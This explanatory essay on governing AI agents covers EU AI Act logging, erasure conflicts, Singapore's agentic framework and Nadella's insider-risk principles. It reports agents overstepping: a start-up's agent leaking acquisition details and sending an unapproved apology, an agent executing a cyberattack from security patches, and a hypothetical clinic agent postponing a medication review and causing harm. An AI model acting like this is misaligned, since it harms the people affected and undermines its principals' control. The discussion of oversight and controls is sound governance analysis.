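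None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need. The current dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as some medical devices.

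Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

The clinic's agent may never come under these rules. In a table of common agents, Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens CVs as high-risk, but a customer-service agent is high-risk only if it feeds into decisions on credit or insurance. An agent that books appointments and emails referrals looks more like the customer-service agent, although one that ranked emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk.

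Even for high-risk agents, Article 12 is vague about what to log. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where logs must include when the system was used, which database it searched, and who verified the match. It does not mention tool calls, delegated authority or context. A draft European standard on logging may fill some of the gap, but Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. A provider could comply with a reasonable reading of Article 12 and still be unable to explain why its agent sent an email.

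Apart from the logs, Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them. A rejected job applicant would at least know that a system was involved and could ask about it.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance is voluntary for most companies, published a concept paper on how organisations could identify and authorise AI agents. Among other things, NIST asked for advice on making agents' logs tamper-proof and on linking each action to the human who authorised it. Aegis already protects its records against tampering, but it does not trace each call all the way back to the person who asked for it.

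### Keeping logs and deleting data

The clinic's fuller record contains the two sentences that the agent emailed, so it is another copy of the patient's data, and one that more people can see. An engineer who has no permission to open medical records could read the diagnosis while debugging the email tool. If the patient asks for deletion, the clinic has to decide what to do about the log.

A copyright lawsuit over ChatGPT raised the same conflict on a much larger scale. The New York Times and other news publishers suing OpenAI wanted the company to keep ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025, OpenAI objected to a duty to preserve everything, citing its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that provide for deletion. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, records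 that objection. There, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to preserve, and store separately, all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

A few days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein rejected a further challenge on 26 June. Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

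On 9 October the same court approved the two sides' agreement, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. Willison (2025), in *23rd October 2025*, notes that it also had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. Users could therefore probably count on a chat deleted in October 2025 being gone, but not one deleted in June. The duty to save new logs had lasted about four and a half months, and most of the people whose chats it covered had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

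Stein's inference is reasonable, but it does not follow that OpenAI had to keep every chat. If the aim was to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles, a random sample could have achieved much of it. For a rate p and a margin of error E, the sample needed for 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

If 1% of chats contained copied text, a sample of about 38,000 chats would be enough to estimate that rate to within 0.1 percentage points. The sample would have to include chats that users wanted to delete, since these might differ from the rest. Sampling would miss most individual cases of copying, which the publishers might want as evidence, but it would have allowed nearly all of the users' deletions to go ahead.

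European law does not fully resolve the conflict either. The AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. Neither law specifies how much of a log entry an organisation should keep after someone asks for deletion.

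Hash chains make the technical side harder, because removing the email's text from entry 2 would break the chain just as tampering would. The clinic can avoid this by planning ahead. It stores the text m outside the chain, along with a long random number r, and puts only their combined code in the chain:

c = H(r ‖ m)

As long as the clinic keeps the text m and the random number r, anyone can check that the text is the original. To delete the text, the clinic destroys both. The code c stays in place and the chain remains valid. The random number keeps people from recovering deleted entries that are easy to guess. There are only tens of thousands of diagnosis codes, so without r an ordinary laptop could hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches.

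Nian and colleagues mention this approach as a possibility but do not establish whether it can preserve enough detail for an audit. At the clinic, the remaining entry would show that the agent emailed a neurologist about patient 4417 at 10:43. That is still information about the patient, and the recipient's specialty hints at the diagnosis. The clinic could replace the patient number with a random code and delete the key that links the two, but then it could no longer find the entry if the patient complained.

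If the clinic deleted the email and the patient later claimed that it had also mentioned a psychiatric illness, neither of them could show whether it had, unless the hospital still had its copy. The clinic should explain this to the patient before deleting anything. In some circumstances, the GDPR also lets people ask an organisation to keep their data but stop using it, which would suit a patient who wants the email kept until someone has dealt with the complaint.

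## Treating AI systems as data assets: the argument for and against

Suppose the clinic's manager asks the privacy officer, who already looks after the patient database, to oversee the letter-writing model and the agent as well. The officer adds both to the clinic's inventory of data assets and fills in the usual columns: owner, supplier, location, data source and deletion date.

This makes sense if an AI system is essentially a body of data. The argument for treating it as one goes like this:

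1. Developers make AI systems from data, and the systems run on data.
2. The systems cause harm when the data are wrong, unlawfully obtained or exposed.
3. Therefore, an organisation that governs the data governs the system.

Few people would defend the argument in such a bare form, but some rules and working habits depend on something like it.

### Whether a system is only its data

AI systems almost literally consist of data. Changing the training data can also change what a system can do, as O'Brien and colleagues showed by leaving out text about biological threats.

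Two systems can share the same weights and context and still differ in what they can do. IMDA illustrates this with a software-engineering agent. In its most restricted form, the agent can see a list of files but must ask before reading one. In its least restricted form, it can browse the web, write code and release new features without asking anyone. Both versions could run on the same model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, which a description of the model leaves out.

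A defender could reply that permissions are data too, since the software reads them from a configuration file. That is correct, but it doesn't help the privacy officer, who knows how to check whether a file is accurate, lawful and secure. A file that lets an agent cancel operations could pass all three checks, and the clinic would still have to decide whether an agent should have that power.

### Whether harm comes from bad data

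Plenty of harm does come from data. Gardhouse and colleagues recall that Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, revealed users' names and home addresses in 2021. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned from past hiring decisions to mark down CVs that mentioned women's activities. Selecting the training data more carefully could have prevented much of the harm in both cases.

In another example, from 2025, a start-up's agent told an outsider confidential details about a possible company acquisition, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. The start-up needed a limit on what the agent could send, even though the leak looks like a data problem. The agent had found the information while working and sent it to the wrong person, rather than repeating something from its training.

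Other harms involve no exposed data. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office for about a month. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Both losses were small, and neither resulted from a data breach. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research on German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense, something algorithms can do using only accurate prices.

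Suppose a doctor at a clinic falls ill, and an AI agent has to move a day's appointments. Its instructions are to keep the calendar full, so it fits in many short visits and postpones an epilepsy patient's medication review by five weeks. The patient's tablets run out after three weeks, and the patient has a seizure. The agent had permission to read every record it used and to move every appointment it moved. The records were accurate and no data left the clinic, so a privacy officer looking for a data breach would find none.

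A model may also have a dangerous ability that no one could trace to particular records. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group described the first known cyberattack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent read security patches, which software companies publish so that customers can protect themselves. It worked out how to exploit the flaws the patches fixed and broke into a server. The skill of turning a patch into an attack probably draws on general programming ability, which a model learns from a huge number of ordinary programs, so a developer could not expect to remove the skill by deleting a few files.

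### What data law can do

The best argument for treating AI systems as data assets is practical. Data protection law already applies, regulators enforce it, and fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of research on governing agents, notes that existing privacy laws still apply wherever AI tools handle personal data. Regulators are acting on this. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that France's data protection authority has published a note on agents, following commentary from its British and Spanish counterparts.

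These laws also cover more than the quality of data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions that a machine alone makes about people, and it might apply to the postponed medication review. In a case about photographs, the FTC ordered Everalbum to destroy its models.

Another argument for treating AI systems as data assets is that data controls can apply before training. Leaving personal data out of training protects it better than any later control, and the protection extends to every copy of the model.

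However, data law is less useful when an agent handles no personal data, such as one that runs a vending machine or controls a pump. Much of the data that shapes an agent's behaviour also reaches it only after training, through searches, emails and its own memory. Even Article 22 would mainly let the patient have a person review the agent's decision to postpone an appointment. It would not specify which appointments the clinic's agent may postpone.

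Data governance could be widened to cover these cases, as Darapaneni and colleagues try to do in their book. They distinguish seven states of information: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They argue that classical governance deals only with collected information and that organisations should govern all seven. This is a useful checklist, but rules about information that a system has "acted upon" are rules about actions. Darapaneni and colleagues need separate controls for those actions, so they keep the name "data governance" but no longer treat governing the data as enough.

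### An inventory without powers

The privacy officer's inventory shows what goes wrong in practice. The left-hand column below is what a data inventory would normally record about the agent, and the right-hand column is what someone would need to know to prevent the seizure or the careless email:

| In the data inventory | Missing from it |
|---|---|
| Supplier and version of the model | Which actions the agent may take, such as moving or cancelling appointments |
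| Where the records and memory are stored | Which outside systems and people it can reach |
| Who owns the data | Who gave the agent its authority, and who can withdraw it |
| Categories of personal data | Who could suffer if it acts wrongly |
| Date for deletion | Which of its actions nobody can undo |

Neely compares this with how companies treat staff. Being a brilliant analyst does not give someone the authority to sign payments, and a company keeps an audited register of who may approve what. Neely believes most organisations have no such register for AI, though the essay gives no figures. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar view from EU law. They find that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design.

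Impact assessments can go wrong in a similar way. The GDPR requires an organisation to assess risky processing beforehand, and the assessment should cover risks to people as well as the data going in. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this works best when the organisation knows in advance what data it will process and why. The clinic may not know this when it uses an agent. An assessor who only lists the agent's inputs and confirms that each is lawful will leave out the calendar.

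The AI Act contains a rule of this narrow kind. Deployers of high-risk systems who control the input data must ensure it is "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The clinic's appointment data could be representative and the agent could still postpone the wrong patient. The Act also requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and organisations that assess credit or insurance risks, to consider the effects on people's fundamental rights. That assessment is a better model because it addresses harm directly. But the deployer carries it out before using the system and updates it when circumstances change, while an agent may behave differently from one task to the next.

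### Article 10 and the duties around it

Article 10 is the AI Act's own data-governance rule. It stands beside other duties for high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues find gaps in each when they apply it to agents:

| Article | What the provider must do | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Record where training and test data came from and how people prepared them, check that they suit the purpose, and look for bias | It covers datasets that exist before the system goes on sale |
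| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | It covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | The Act does not clearly require the deployer to put complex oversight measures into practice |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Achieve suitable accuracy and resist errors, faults and attacks | Many of an agent's tasks have no single correct answer, and the examples of robustness are mostly back-ups and fail-safes |

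Suppose the clinic buys an agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency, which would be high-risk. The supplier has trained it on 200,000 past cases, checked that they include enough elderly patients, and documented everything. This is worthwhile because an agent trained on few elderly patients might underestimate how ill they are. The clinic then connects the agent to a tool that can send patients home. The agent is now much more dangerous, but the supplier's documents under Article 10 are still complete and correct.

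The Act requires more of a provider than compliance with Article 10, and Nannini and colleagues list separate draft standards for dataset quality, human oversight and robustness. The law as a whole therefore does not adopt the data-asset view. The danger is that organisations will probably work more thoroughly on datasets than on oversight, because dataset work is easier. A provider can finish a file about a fixed dataset and give it to an inspector, but it is much harder to show that a tired nurse at three in the morning would notice a bad ranking and overrule it.

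Article 10 is also narrow as a data rule. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it assumes a finite dataset, which a provider can clean or pseudonymise before the system goes into use. An agent may take in a new email and act on it within seconds. The Act requires risk management throughout the system's use, but it has no equally continuous duty covering the data the system takes in. An organisation that took seriously the view of AI systems as data assets would want such a duty.

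### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework for agentic AI starts from what agents do instead of treating them as data assets. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework in January, and IMDA published a revised version in May. The framework asks organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

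IMDA lists five kinds of harm: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Its advice on choosing suitable tasks for agents gives ten factors that affect risk. One is access to sensitive data, and others include whether the agent can change records or only read them, how complex its task is, and whether its actions can be reversed. Under this framework, the clinic would have had to consider postponed appointments before switching the agent on.

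One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might apply this. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets and requests for access, go to an agent that acts without an engineer. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
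- For about 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

Dayos describes the requests in the largest group as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. If the agent lets the wrong person into a folder of salaries, an engineer can withdraw the permission two weeks later, but the person has already read the files. A data officer would probably have spotted this, since the harm comes from what the folder contains, not how easily a setting can be changed. A company that tiers actions still needs someone who knows which data are sensitive.

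The framework's other weakness is its lack of legal force. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The rules that fit agents best are therefore optional. Europe's binding rules fit agents less well and have not yet taken effect.

### The system as a product

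The AI Act borrows its basic structure from product-safety law, under which a manufacturer has to make a product safe before selling it and an authority can order a recall. These rules cover bad design even when the training data were flawless. If the clinic's agent regularly ignored prescription expiry dates, a regulator could ask why the supplier had sold it in that state, whether or not the fault involved data.

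The difficulty is that a buyer can change the product. If a supplier offers eight optional tools, customers can combine them in

2⁸ = 256

ways, before anyone sets the permissions for each tool. The supplier cannot test them all, and would not know that the clinic had told the agent to keep the calendar full. The companies that make the tools may be neither system providers nor model providers under the Act, so the law reaches them mainly through contracts.

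Product rules also depend on knowing what a product is for. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts tried to sort 106 uses of AI into the Act's risk categories and could not settle on one for nearly 40% of them. California and New York avoid part of this problem by placing extra duties on large developers instead of on particular kinds of system, so a small company with a very capable agent could escape those duties.

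### The system as a delegate

Raji and Bashir found two main ways of describing agents in the 21 peer-reviewed papers they examined. Some authors treat an agent as a tool that pursues goals by itself, and others treat it as the agent of a principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The second description comes from agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as an estate agent selling a house. Under that law, a delegate must use their authority loyally, and the principal is generally bound by what the delegate does within it.

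This description suits the postponed review better than any of the others. A human receptionist told to keep the calendar full would understand that the doctors did not want patients to run out of medicine. Agency law expects a delegate to interpret instructions this reasonably, so the clinic can ask whether its agent did. The clinic also could not excuse itself by saying that the agent made the decision. Because loyalty matters, a clinic would want to know whether an agent that recommends medicines favours a company that pays the agent's supplier.

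But agency law relies on the delegate being a person. A receptionist who ignores the clinic's wishes may lose the job, and an estate agent who cheats a client may have to pay damages. An AI agent has no money and no career, so neither threat applies. It is also unclear what counts as one delegate when a single model runs in 200 sessions at once, each with different instructions. Agency law also mostly covers principals and the people who deal with their delegates. The patient who had the seizure was neither the agent's principal nor a party to any deal with it, so they would have to rely on other law, such as medical negligence.

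### The system as an insider

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced models as they treat powerful employees. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, so companies should plan for both without assuming malice. They already know how to do this with staff by establishing who someone is, limiting what that person may do, and keeping records.

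*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports the essay's seven principles. No important result should depend on a single model, and models should not check their own work. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. Companies should test the whole system continuously, decide for themselves what a model may do, and audit it independently. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task, and the company should promptly tell those affected when something goes wrong.

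Nadella starts by objecting to the data view on the grounds that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. That is slightly too strong, because repeated retraining can show that a group of documents caused a recurring behaviour, at least in a small model. But the claim holds for a single action by a large commercial model, and a company cannot wait for an explanation before it limits what the model can do. Nadella therefore wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", with the controls outside the model.

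The comparison with employees has limits because a hundred clinics that use the same model, unlike a hundred receptionists, may all make the same mistake on the same day. Nadella's principle of using several models helps only if the models fail in different ways. The emergency brake also depends on someone noticing the problem in time, and nobody at the clinic would have pressed it over a routine change to the calendar. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that an automatic shutdown needs triggers that engineers can specify in advance, and that reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to.

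Insider controls primarily protect the company. They are good at stopping an agent that disobeys its employer or comes under an outsider's influence, but less effective against one that does exactly what its employer wants at someone else's expense, such as setting prices to keep margins high. Recording every meaningful action can also conflict with a patient's right to erasure.

Nadella combines the insider view with a concern about data. According to ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model without giving up*, he warned in July that many companies are "paying twice" for AI, because the provider also gains access to their private knowledge. An emergency brake does not address this concern. The clinic could limit its agent's permissions, log every tool call and stop the agent at any moment, and still send patients' records to an outside supplier every time the agent ran.
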